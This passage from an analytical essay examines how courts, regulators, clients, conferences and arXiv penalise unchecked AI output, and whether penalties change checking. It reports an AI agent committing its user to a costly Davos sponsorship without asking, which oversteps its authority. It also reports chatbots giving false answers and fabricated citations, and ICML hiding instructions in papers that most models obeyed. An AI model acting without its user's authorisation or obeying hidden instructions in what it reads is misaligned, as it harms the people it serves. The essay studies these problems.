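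Hospitals have tested similar routines. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist. But when David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, they found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been due to chance. The results may differ because the first hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, while many in Ontario were meeting a government requirement. A court that orders a firm to adopt a policy may likewise see little improvement.

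A second reader also helps less if the first has already told them the answer. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital give drugs that required two people to check the dose, and found that the two rarely worked out the dose independently. A legal reviewer who receives a draft marked "all citations confirmed" is in a similar position, and should start from the database instead of the drafter's notes.

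Firms could test their reviews by planting a false citation in an occasional draft and removing it before filing. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers found 18 of 20 planted fakes, the firm would have a rough estimate of its detection rate, which no court has for the filings it receives.

### The vendor's share

The company that sells an AI tool also affects how much its users check. In *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, a California federal court ordered lawyers to explain a filing with one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones. According to Charlotin, they replied that they had used Lexis+ AI and that its maker, LexisNexis, had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". The parties later agreed to dismiss the case, so it gives little guidance on how far such advertising excuses a lawyer.

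It should not excuse much, because looking up three cases is quick and a lawyer has a duty to do it whatever the tool. Independent tests had also contradicted the broadest reading of the claim. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools in 2024 and reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that Lexis+ AI gave false or unsupported answers to about 17% of their questions, and Westlaw's tool to about 33%. The tools have changed since, but the study shows how a citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer.

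The vendor may still deserve part of the penalty. Suppose lawyers use a tool for 10,000 briefs a year, errors in 2% of them cause $5,000 of harm each, and a $300,000 improvement would halve the errors. The improvement would prevent $500,000 of harm a year, but no single user would pay for it. In principle, the vendor could charge more for the better tool, just as a firm and its employee can adjust wages to reflect who pays a fine. But that requires customers to know the error rate, because a customer who believes the tool never errs sees no reason to pay for improvements or to check its answers.

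Courts can't sanction the vendor under Rule 11, because the vendor files nothing. A sanctioned lawyer could sue it for misrepresentation, although subscription contracts often limit such claims. Consumer regulators can act on false advertising directly. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making unsupported claims that its service performed like a human lawyer.

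Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing liability according to the record of the user's interaction with the AI system, which shows what the user asked for, what the system did and where it departed from the task. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to approach the organisers, but it never asked him about the payment.

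In *Mata v. Avianca*, another of Yao's examples, the user bears a larger share. The chatbot supplied convincing legal materials, but a lawyer filed them with the court. Yao compares such cases to professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, where the outcome depends partly on who relied on whose expertise. The proposal would also require developers to meet a standard that includes "epistemic transparency". For a research tool, this could mean showing which statements come from a retrieved opinion and which the model produced from memory.

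If the division of liability depended on what the screen disclosed, a vendor could put "check all citations" under every answer and shift the whole loss to its customers. A first-time user would learn from such a warning that the tool can err, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which of 20 citations to open first. A vendor should get more credit for marking the citations it could not match to a database, and less if it advertises perfect accuracy and puts the warning in small print.

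The lawyer's share also has to stay large enough to make checking worthwhile. If the full penalty is $20,000 and the vendor bears half, a lawyer who files an unchecked GPT-5.1 brief with a one-in-four chance of detection still expects to lose $1,850, so it is worth spending $500 to check the brief. If the vendor bore 90%, the lawyer's expected loss would fall to $370, less than the check would cost. People without lawyers have a stronger claim against the vendor than lawyers do, since they are more likely to believe its advertising and have less access to the databases that would expose an error.

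## Penalties outside the courtroom

In court, an opponent has a reason to look for errors, and a judge can order someone to pay for them. Most work that people hand to AI systems gets no such scrutiny. A consultant's report goes to a client, a chatbot's answer to a customer, and a scientific paper to unpaid reviewers. The chance of being caught depends on who happens to read the output, and the penalty depends on contracts, small claims, regulators and conference organisers.

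### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The department published the review on 4 July 2025, and Deloitte later admitted using AI to produce it. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the review cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

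Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. Few readers would have known those colleagues' work well enough to be suspicious, and Rudge would never have seen the report if the department had kept it private. Errors in unpublished consulting reports must be far less likely to be caught.

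A client also has less reason than an opposing lawyer to expose a false reference, because doing so embarrasses the client too. Tadros and Karp note that the corrected version went quietly onto the department's website on the Friday before a long weekend.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, so it kept about 78% of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review still stood. SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors* reports that Rudge objected that the original claims seemed to lack a solid basis in evidence. His objection is reasonable, because if a firm can replace the references without changing the conclusions, the conclusions probably didn't rest on those references.

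The refund was a small part of the fee, but it was much larger than the cost of checking the references. If a report has 140 references and a consultant charging A$300 an hour takes ten minutes to look up each one, the whole check costs A$7,000. With a A$97,000 refund at stake, the check is worth paying for if an unchecked report has more than about a 7% chance of leading to a refund, even ignoring the bad publicity. The people who skipped the check either thought the chance was lower, did not expect to pay the refund themselves, or never considered the risk.

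A refund can't exceed what the client paid, which is a problem when bad advice could cause losses larger than the fee. A flawed review of a welfare system could cost jobseekers millions of dollars, but the consultant would lose at most its A$440,000 fee unless the client sued for damages, which consulting contracts often limit too.

The department indicated that future consultancy contracts might include stricter rules on AI, according to SightsIn Plus. A duty to disclose AI use would be the easiest term to write, but it would have the same weakness as disclosure rules in court. A better term would let the client hold back the last instalment until it has checked a random sample of references. If 14 of 140 references are false, checking 20 at random takes a little over three hours and has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false reference. Because detection is that likely, the deduction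 for a false reference need not be much larger than the harm it causes.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a civil tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or about 812 with interest and fees.

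The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) explain in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. California's AB 316 has since ruled out a similar argument. Yao notes that it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

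Airline staff cannot read each chatbot answer before the customer does, so verification means testing the chatbot against the airline's own policies. One test of the bereavement question would have protected every later customer who asked it. Such a test takes little work for each person protected, but a company may still have little reason to run it.

Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer, each loses $650, and ten of them sue and win. The customers lose $650,000 in total, but the airline pays only $8,120, at $812 a claim. A $20,000 testing programme that prevented all the errors would save customers $650,000 but cost the airline more than it saved in claims. To make the airline bear the full harm, each successful claimant would have to receive *h*/*p*, or $65,000, but the tribunal can award only compensation, and its limit for small claims is $5,000.

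Ten claims in 1,000 may be too high an estimate. A customer has to discover that the answer was wrong, still have a record of it, and think a few hundred dollars is worth the trouble. The company can also pay the few who complain persistently, which costs little and leaves no ruling for others to find. Publicity partly made up for this in Moffatt's case. Newspapers around the world covered it, and by then the chatbot seemed to be gone from the airline's website. Such rulings would attract much less attention if they became common.

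A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected, would address the underdeterrence more directly. If all 1,000 customers recovered their losses, the airline would pay $650,000 without the need for a multiplier. But somebody has to identify the customers, which is hard if the company has deleted its chat records.

Some later rulings on chatbots have gone against the claimant. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and because the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it. In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim by a user who had received wrong information about a university from a chatbot, along with a promise of 100,000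 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company.

These cases concerned developers of general-purpose chatbots, whereas Air Canada deployed a chatbot to answer questions about its own fares. It is sensible to treat the two differently, because an airline can check an answer about its refund policy far more easily than its customers can, while OpenAI cannot check in advance every statement ChatGPT might make about a stranger.

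The Georgia court's reliance on warnings would set a worrying precedent for deployers. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on how people use AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. If a general warning protected a company from liability, the company would stop testing its chatbot, and most customers would still not check its answers. A warning should reduce liability only if it is specific enough to change what customers do.

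Some losses never reach a tribunal. Sebastian Heyneman, whose AI agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos while he slept, told the organisers that he could not pay. Yao reports that they threatened to bar him from the event and that he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Because he wanted to attend, the organisers could get a payment without proving that the agent's promise bound him. A customer with a complaint about an airline rarely has such leverage.

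### Fines scaled to turnover

A regulator can act without a victim bringing a claim, and it can set a fine above the harm to one person. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators this power over deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises deployers' duties: they must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents.

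These duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex I, which concerns product safety. Regulators therefore cannot have fined anyone for breaching Article 26, and nobody yet knows how strictly they will enforce it.

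Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* reports that Article 99(4) caps a deployer's fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two. The table shows these ceilings for three imaginary companies. A ceiling is high enough to match a harm if it is at least *h*/*p*.

| Company's annual turnover | Highest possible fine | Largest harm it can match, 25% detection | Largest harm it can match, 1% detection |
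|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €15,000 | €600 |
| €400 million | €15 million | €3.75 million | €150,000 |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €75 million | €3 million |

Turnover is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a recruitment agency with a turnover of €2 million uses an unsupervised AI system that wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants, each of whom loses €500. The harm is €1 million, and if the chance of detection is 25%, the right fine is €4 million. But the agency can't be fined more than €60,000, or 3% of its turnover, so its expected fine is 1.5% of the harm. If a bank with a turnover of €10 billion did the same thing, a regulator could fine it up to 75 times the right amount.

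The low ceiling for small companies has a practical justification, because a recruitment agency of that size could not pay €4 million. But the Act gives small companies the same weak incentive to be careful that people with few assets have. For them, the better tool would be an order to stop using the system until someone competent supervises it.

For large companies, the high ceiling does no harm as long as regulators set the fine by other criteria. Article 99 requires them to consider the damage, the number of people affected, whether the company was negligent and whether it reported the breach itself. It does not mention the chance of detection. A regulator that started from turnover and adjusted only slightly for these factors would fine a supermarket chain more than a specialist recruiter for the same mistake, although the recruiter probably causes much more of this kind of harm.

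The simple model omits one argument for basing fines on turnover. In that model, a company with €10 billion in sales would spend €500 to avoid an expected fine of €750, just as a small one would. In practice, its managers may never hear about such a small sum. Perhaps only a fine large enough for the board to hear about would change how the company supervises its AI systems.

A company can breach Article 26 by failing to supervise a system, even if nobody is harmed. The system's logs may help a regulator prove the breach, but they are better evidence of what the system produced than of whether anyone considered it. A person who approves 400 automated rejections in an hour may leave the same log entries as someone who read the applications.

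Most of the careless delegation described so far would fall outside Article 26 anyway, because a lawyer drafting a brief or a consultant writing a report is not using a high-risk system. Article 50, on transparency, covers more of it, and the law firm COBALT notes that its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, ahead of the new dates. One of these duties requires deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

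This exception lets publishers choose between labelling the text and checking it. If readers distrust the label, publishers gain by having someone review the text. But a quick read for style might count as human review, and then publishers could skip the label after the kind of check that Peter LoDuca carried out in *Mata*. The same 3% ceiling applies to breaches of Article 50, but to prove a breach, a regulator would have to find out what happened inside the publisher's office.

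### Conferences that reject papers

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers accept or reject it. Careless delegation has spread to both sides, with some authors submitting papers that contain invented references and some reviewers submitting reviews that a chatbot wrote. Fortune (2026) reported in January that reviewers had missed fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences.

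Organisers responded that year by looking for misuse systematically. The table compares what they did, based on their own accounts. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) covers the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICLR (2026) covers the International Conference on Learning Representations, ACL covers the Association for Computational Linguistics, and NeurIPS (2026) covers the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for an opinion.

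| Conference | Conduct penalised | How organisers found it | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Using AI to review after agreeing not to | Hidden phrases, then a human check | 497 |
| ICLR | Non-existent or badly wrong references | Automated lookup, then at least three people | Some of 779 rejected without full review for all reasons |
| ACL | Non-existent references in accepted papers | Automated flag, then human experts | Over 100 |
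| NeurIPS position papers | Text substantially written by AI | AI-text detector | 178, with 123 more asked for proof |

ICML's organisers let reviewers state a preference for a policy that banned AI or one that allowed limited use, and did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy. They then hid an instruction in the file of every submitted paper, invisible to human readers, for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

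The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each of the 795 in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001.

Guilty reviewers could escape detection much more easily. Most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could avoid being caught by finding the instruction or rewriting the AI's text. The use of hidden instructions was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Reviewers were therefore most likely to be caught if they uploaded the paper and pasted the answer without much thought. A court would struggle to focus detection on the most careless people in this way.

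ICML asks each paper's authors to name one author who will review other papers in return. If that person broke the ban on using AI, the organisers rejected the paper. Suppose AI saves a reviewer three hours, worth $180, and rejection delays the reviewer's own paper by several months, which costs $2,000. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 9%. Someone who planned to paste in the AI's answer faced a much higher chance, so most of the 506 reviewers probably didn't know about the hidden phrases or didn't believe they would work.

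The penalty has two weaknesses. It punished co-authors, who had no practical way to see the offending review, and it punished reviewers for using AI whether or not they had checked the result. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews. The organisers were enforcing a promise, and a broken promise is much easier to prove than carelessness. Some of the reviewers they caught may have read both the paper and the AI's review with care.

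ICLR and ACL more directly targeted authors' failure to check their papers, by looking for references that did not exist. ICLR's software compared references with several bibliographic databases and the web. The software had a "significant" false positive rate, partly because authors had translated foreign titles into English, so area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers, examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. Authors could appeal. ACL also had experts confirm each automated flag. Neither conference published the error rate of the whole process, but the human checks must have removed most of the false alarms. An author who has cited a real paper can also easily prove it.

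Rejection, like the dismissal of a lawsuit, is hardest on people with the strongest work, and the size of the penalty has little to do with how many references were false. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions, so the average author rejected over a false reference lost roughly a one-in-four chance of publication there. Authors whose papers had no chance of acceptance lost nothing. ACL had already accepted the papers it later rejected, so their authors lost a guaranteed publication, although they could submit again through the normal process.

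Rejecting a paper has advantages that fines lack. It can penalise a student who has no savings to pay a fine. Conference organisers don't have to collect anything, and they can act within weeks, before the paper enters the scientific record. They also have all the submissions, so they can run the same check on every paper, which no court yet does with briefs.

NeurIPS relied on much weaker evidence. Its position-paper track required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for tasks such as copy-editing. The organisers ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether passages are AI-generated. They rejected 77 papers because at least 90% of the passages looked AI-written, and another 101 with lower scores because of other evidence, such as a false declaration that the authors had used no AI. For 123 more, authors had to prove their own contribution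 from the document's version history.

Audits had put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT scored below 50%. That is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. It is harder to establish whether it can distinguish permitted editing from forbidden drafting. The organisers tested this on ten short passages and got no false alarms, but that result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A whole paper needs many flagged passages to reach the threshold, which lowers the risk, but the test was too small to justify rejecting 77 papers on the score alone with no ordinary right of appeal.

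The detector also can't show whether anyone checked the text. The NeurIPS organisers argue that AI-written papers shift the work of verification to reviewers, who can't know whether the authors verified every line. This is a fair reason to ban AI drafting, but drafting with AI is a different offence from failing to check the text. An author who drafted with AI loses the paper even after checking everything, and the detector doesn't catch someone who wrote every word but copied five invented references from a chatbot.

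ICLR was more cautious with similar tools. It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs treated a flag as one sign of a possibly poor review, and reviewers lost their place in the pool only if chairs repeatedly judged their reviews to be bad. This is a better way to use a detector, because a flag only prompts a closer look and a penalty requires stronger evidence.

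### A year's ban from arXiv

Many scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before any journal reviews them. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain incontrovertible evidence that they did not check AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from the model, like a note telling the author to insert the actual results. Software looks for suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses.

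The ban requires obvious evidence, so it punishes carelessness without an argument about what a careful author would have done. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, asked in an interview with Nature what else authors had failed to check if they missed such simple things. Looking up a reference is much easier than verifying an experiment, so an invented reference is an easily spotted sign of problems that would take far more work to find.

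After the year ends, some authors must have their work pass peer review before arXiv will post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that this requirement typically ends after three such papers. The requirement makes a repeat offence more likely to be detected and leaves most of the checking to peer reviewers.

Everyone listed as an author on a paper normally shares the ban. For a paper with ten authors, the total penalty is ten times what a single author would face, although the harm is the same. A shared ban gives each author a reason to ask who has checked the references. It may also lead all ten to waste effort by checking them separately. arXiv leaves physics collaborations with thousands of members to find and punish the person responsible, and may suspend that person as well.

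There are too many false references for bans to reach most offenders. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other repositories, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. If each affected paper had three, about 49,000 papers from that year would qualify for a ban under arXiv's rule. Yin also found that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these errors. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at that scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

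A low chance of detection matters less with a year-long ban from arXiv than with a small fine. Suppose a year's access to arXiv is worth $10,000 to a researcher and checking a paper's references costs $100. If the paper is likely to contain a false reference, checking is worth the money even when arXiv catches only 2% of offenders. But the ban deters only researchers who know about it, which is why arXiv publicised it. Yin found false references to be especially common among small teams and early-career researchers, who may be the least likely to know.

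Bans can also work without deterring anyone, because they keep out the people who cause the most trouble. According to Gault (2026), Dietterich said in October that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting a large number of low-quality papers. Banning a hundred such authors could save moderators more time than deterring thousands of occasional offenders. As critics pointed out to Nature, some banned authors will post their work elsewhere. Only an agreement among repositories to share their bans would stop that.

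Submissions to arXiv have kept rising since May. According to arXiv figures reported by Gault, they went from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In October arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month. It still received 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals are weak evidence of the ban's effect, because it penalizes authors for submitting unchecked papers, not for submitting many. An author who starts checking every reference can still submit as many AI-assisted papers as before, up to the monthly limit, and each one takes up a moderator's time.

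## Whether penalties have changed how people check

Cases of unchecked AI output in American courts have multiplied since the *Mata* ruling of June 2023. In Charlotin's database, Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. Across all countries, and including people without lawyers, cases rose eightfold in a year, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Penalties also grew, with the largest rising from $5,000 in *Mata* to $110,204 in *Couvrette*.

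Many judges and researchers conclude that sanctions have not deterred lawyers. Rodriguez infers from the rise in cases that the current Rule 11 cannot deter them, and quotes a federal judge in Indiana who wrote in May 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Liu and colleagues think the growing number of cases undermines the hope that well-known sanctions would make people more careful. Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem "is getting worse—not better".

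The Indiana judge reached that conclusion early. Vaquill's count includes only 18 decisions about lawyers from 2023 and 2024 combined, so in the spring of 2025 many lawyers may not have heard of any penalty except the one in *Mata*.

### Why cases can rise while lawyers become more careful

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain a false citation, and what share of the filings with false citations lead to a decision that a tracker finds. Penalties are supposed to reduce the share with a false citation, but nobody has measured that share. Suppose lawyers file 50,000 AI-assisted papers in one year, 2% contain a false citation, and 5% of those lead to a recorded decision. The result would be 50 recorded cases. The table shows two ways that number could rise to 300.

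| | AI-assisted filings | Share with a false citation | Share of those recorded | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50,000 | 2% | 5% | 50 |
| Later year, if lawyers take more care | 300,000 | 1% | 10% | 300 |
| Later year, if lawyers take less care | 150,000 | 4% | 5% | 300 |

If lawyers take more care, the share of faulty filings halves, but cases still rise sixfold. Without that improvement, there would be 600 cases. A researcher who saw only the last column could not tell whether lawyers had become more careful or less careful.

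The real figures are just as inconclusive. If cases continue at the pace recorded up to early October, 2026 will end with about 466 American cases involving lawyers, 2.25 times as many as 2025. If the number of AI-assisted filings and the chance that a faulty one led to a recorded decision each rose by half, they would account for the whole increase, with no change in the share of AI-assisted filings that were faulty.

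The jump from 14 cases to 207 is harder to explain in this way. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that 30% of lawyers used AI in 2024, and a different survey found 54% at private firms in 2025. If AI-assisted filings grew at the same rate, the share with faults could have stayed the same only if a faulty filing became about eight times as likely to lead to a recorded decision. That likelihood probably did rise a good deal, because judges learned to recognise invented cases and Charlotin began his database that year, but an eightfold rise is a lot to assume, so lawyers may well have become less careful in 2025.

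Newer models also cite more cases per brief. At GPT-4o's error rate, going from 10 citations to 20 raises the chance that at least one is false from 12% to 22%. The share of faulty filings can therefore rise without any change in the model's accuracy or the lawyer's habits.

Courts also take months to penalize a filing. In *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026), lawyers for the city of New Orleans filed a motion with nine false citations in January, and the court ruled on 20 March. In *Fletcher*, about five months passed between the brief and the fine. Delays this short cannot explain a rise over three years, but they can make a single penalty look useless. In December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock of northern Mississippi ordered a lawyer to pay more than $20,000, as Bloomberg Law reported, and in June 2026 she fined four more lawyers. But two of the four had already admitted at a January hearing that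 they had not confirmed some of the cases they cited, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations*. They may well have filed those papers before the December order.

The number of cases may be growing more slowly. Charlotin's worldwide count grew by about five cases a day between 17 May and 10 October 2026, and by about 3.4 a day from then until 23 November. The difference may only reflect how fast he adds decisions.

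The court record is also poor evidence about strong penalties, because few lawyers have faced one. Only about 27% of Vaquill's American entries involving lawyers record a payment, and 20% a professional sanction. Suppose that readers notice one false citation in four, and that 27% of the lawyers they catch pay the median of $3,000. The expected payment is then about $200, which is less than the $500 a lawyer would spend on a check. Damage to a lawyer's reputation adds to that, but the economic model still predicts much of the carelessness that judges complain about. Rising case numbers are therefore consistent with the theory that penalties work when they are large and likely enough.

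### Better counts and a better comparison

Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor, argues in Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that Congress should make the federal courts publish totals of AI-related sanctions and fee awards. The courts' administrative office already publishes such figures each year for sanctions on debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases. Roberts would require the new figures by amending 28 U.S.C. 476, a law on judicial statistics, without changing what judges may punish. The figures could help show whether larger sanctions deter offenders and whether orders to disclose AI use have any effect.

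Compulsory reporting would fix one weakness of the present data, which depend on what judges publish and what trackers find. It would not show how many filings were prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed, so a court that looked harder for fakes would report more sanctions and seem to have a worse problem. The reports would also leave out state courts. They would be more useful if they gave the date of each faulty filing and included cases where a judge found a false citation but imposed no sanction.

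The before-and-after comparison that could test the Tenth Circuit's certificate could also test a penalty. Oregon is a good place to do this because its Court of Appeals announced fixed fines for false citations in late 2025. Researchers could compare Oregon briefs from the year before and the year after the announcement with briefs from states whose courts announced no fixed fines. Better AI models and national news coverage affect all these courts, so a larger fall in false citations in Oregon would probably be due to the fines. Sorting the briefs by filing date would remove the problem of delay, and checking every citation would remove the effect of better detection.

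Such a study would need a large sample. Suppose 2% of briefs contain an invented case and the prices cut this to 1% in Oregon, with no change elsewhere. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the researchers would need about 5,400 briefs from each group of courts in each year, or about 21,500 in all. A small state's appeals court may not receive that many. If they also counted misquoted and misdescribed cases, and the share of faulty briefs fell from 20% to 10%, about 1,800 briefs in all would be enough, but people would have to read the cited cases.

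A court could get a clearer answer by randomly selecting half of the lawyers as they open cases and notifying them of its citation audits and the fine for false citations. Some of them would tell colleagues in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Nobody appears to have run a study of either kind, so the closest evidence on checking comes from experiments outside the courts.

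### Having to answer for mistakes

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits. This is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

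On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing 82% on average when its instructions were correct 94% of the time. So people can distrust a system, know where to find the right answer, and still not look. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

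Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found something similar among 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

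Professionals responded less than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it was imposed, were more likely to double-check the automation, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may be the ones who feel accountable. Pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's request to justify themselves adds little. Lawyers can also lose their licences, and they sign what they file, so the results for pilots are probably a better guide to them than the results for students.

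People in all these experiments had to explain themselves but faced no financial penalty, so the treatment is closer to a judge's order to explain a filing than to a fine.

### Paying people to be right

Other researchers have varied how much people earn for correct answers when they use AI advice. Losing a bonus for a wrong answer costs as much as a fine of the same size, though people may mind the fine more.

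In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 114 people to solve mazes with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. A larger bonus reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, by 0.93 on the scale of their statistical model (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced it more, by 2.47 (95% interval 1.72 to 3.36), though the comparison depends on how large the bonus was and how clear the highlighting was.

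Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why both should matter. Let *P*(AI) be the chance that the AI is right and *P*(H) the chance that the person would be right after working alone. A correct answer earns *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working alone takes effort worth *λ*. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

If the effort is worth 2 pence, a correct answer earns 6 pence and mistakes cost nothing, the last term is 2/6. The person then accepts the AI's answer even when it is up to 33 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. A penalty of 14 pence for a wrong answer reduces that gap to 10 points. Cutting the effort to 0.6 pence has the same effect without any penalty. Raising the penalty never closes the gap entirely, because some effort always remains.

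Holstein and colleagues tested this model with 180 people who classified 30 distorted images, varying the reward instead of the penalty. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they answered correctly without taking the AI's advice. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for a correct independent answer, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. All three schemes could pay at most £1.80. The bonus limited to low-confidence images reduced overreliance and improved results. The bonus available on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra pence.

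Courts could cause the same problem by offering leniency to any lawyer who produces a log of checks. Lawyers would then have a reason to fill logs with easy lookups. Leniency for checking the items most likely to be wrong, such as quotations and summaries of obscure cases, would be closer to the scheme that worked.

Two other recent studies found limits to the effect of financial incentives. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered a bonus for accuracy to people who rated factual claims with AI help. The bonus did not significantly raise their overall accuracy or reduce overreliance, though it seemed to help on the harder examples. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when money was at stake, people asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they remained less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI to ask.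 A lawyer who cannot confirm a case should leave it out of a brief. If the finding carries over to lawyers, a fine might make them more accurate without making them drop the citations they are unsure of.

Most research on AI advice does not measure checking. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, all of which examine whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six of which examine whether they verified it. Data on reliance alone do not distinguish someone who rejected a false citation after reading the case from someone who rejected it on a hunch. The review also found that cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, whereas explanations without sources can increase that reliance.

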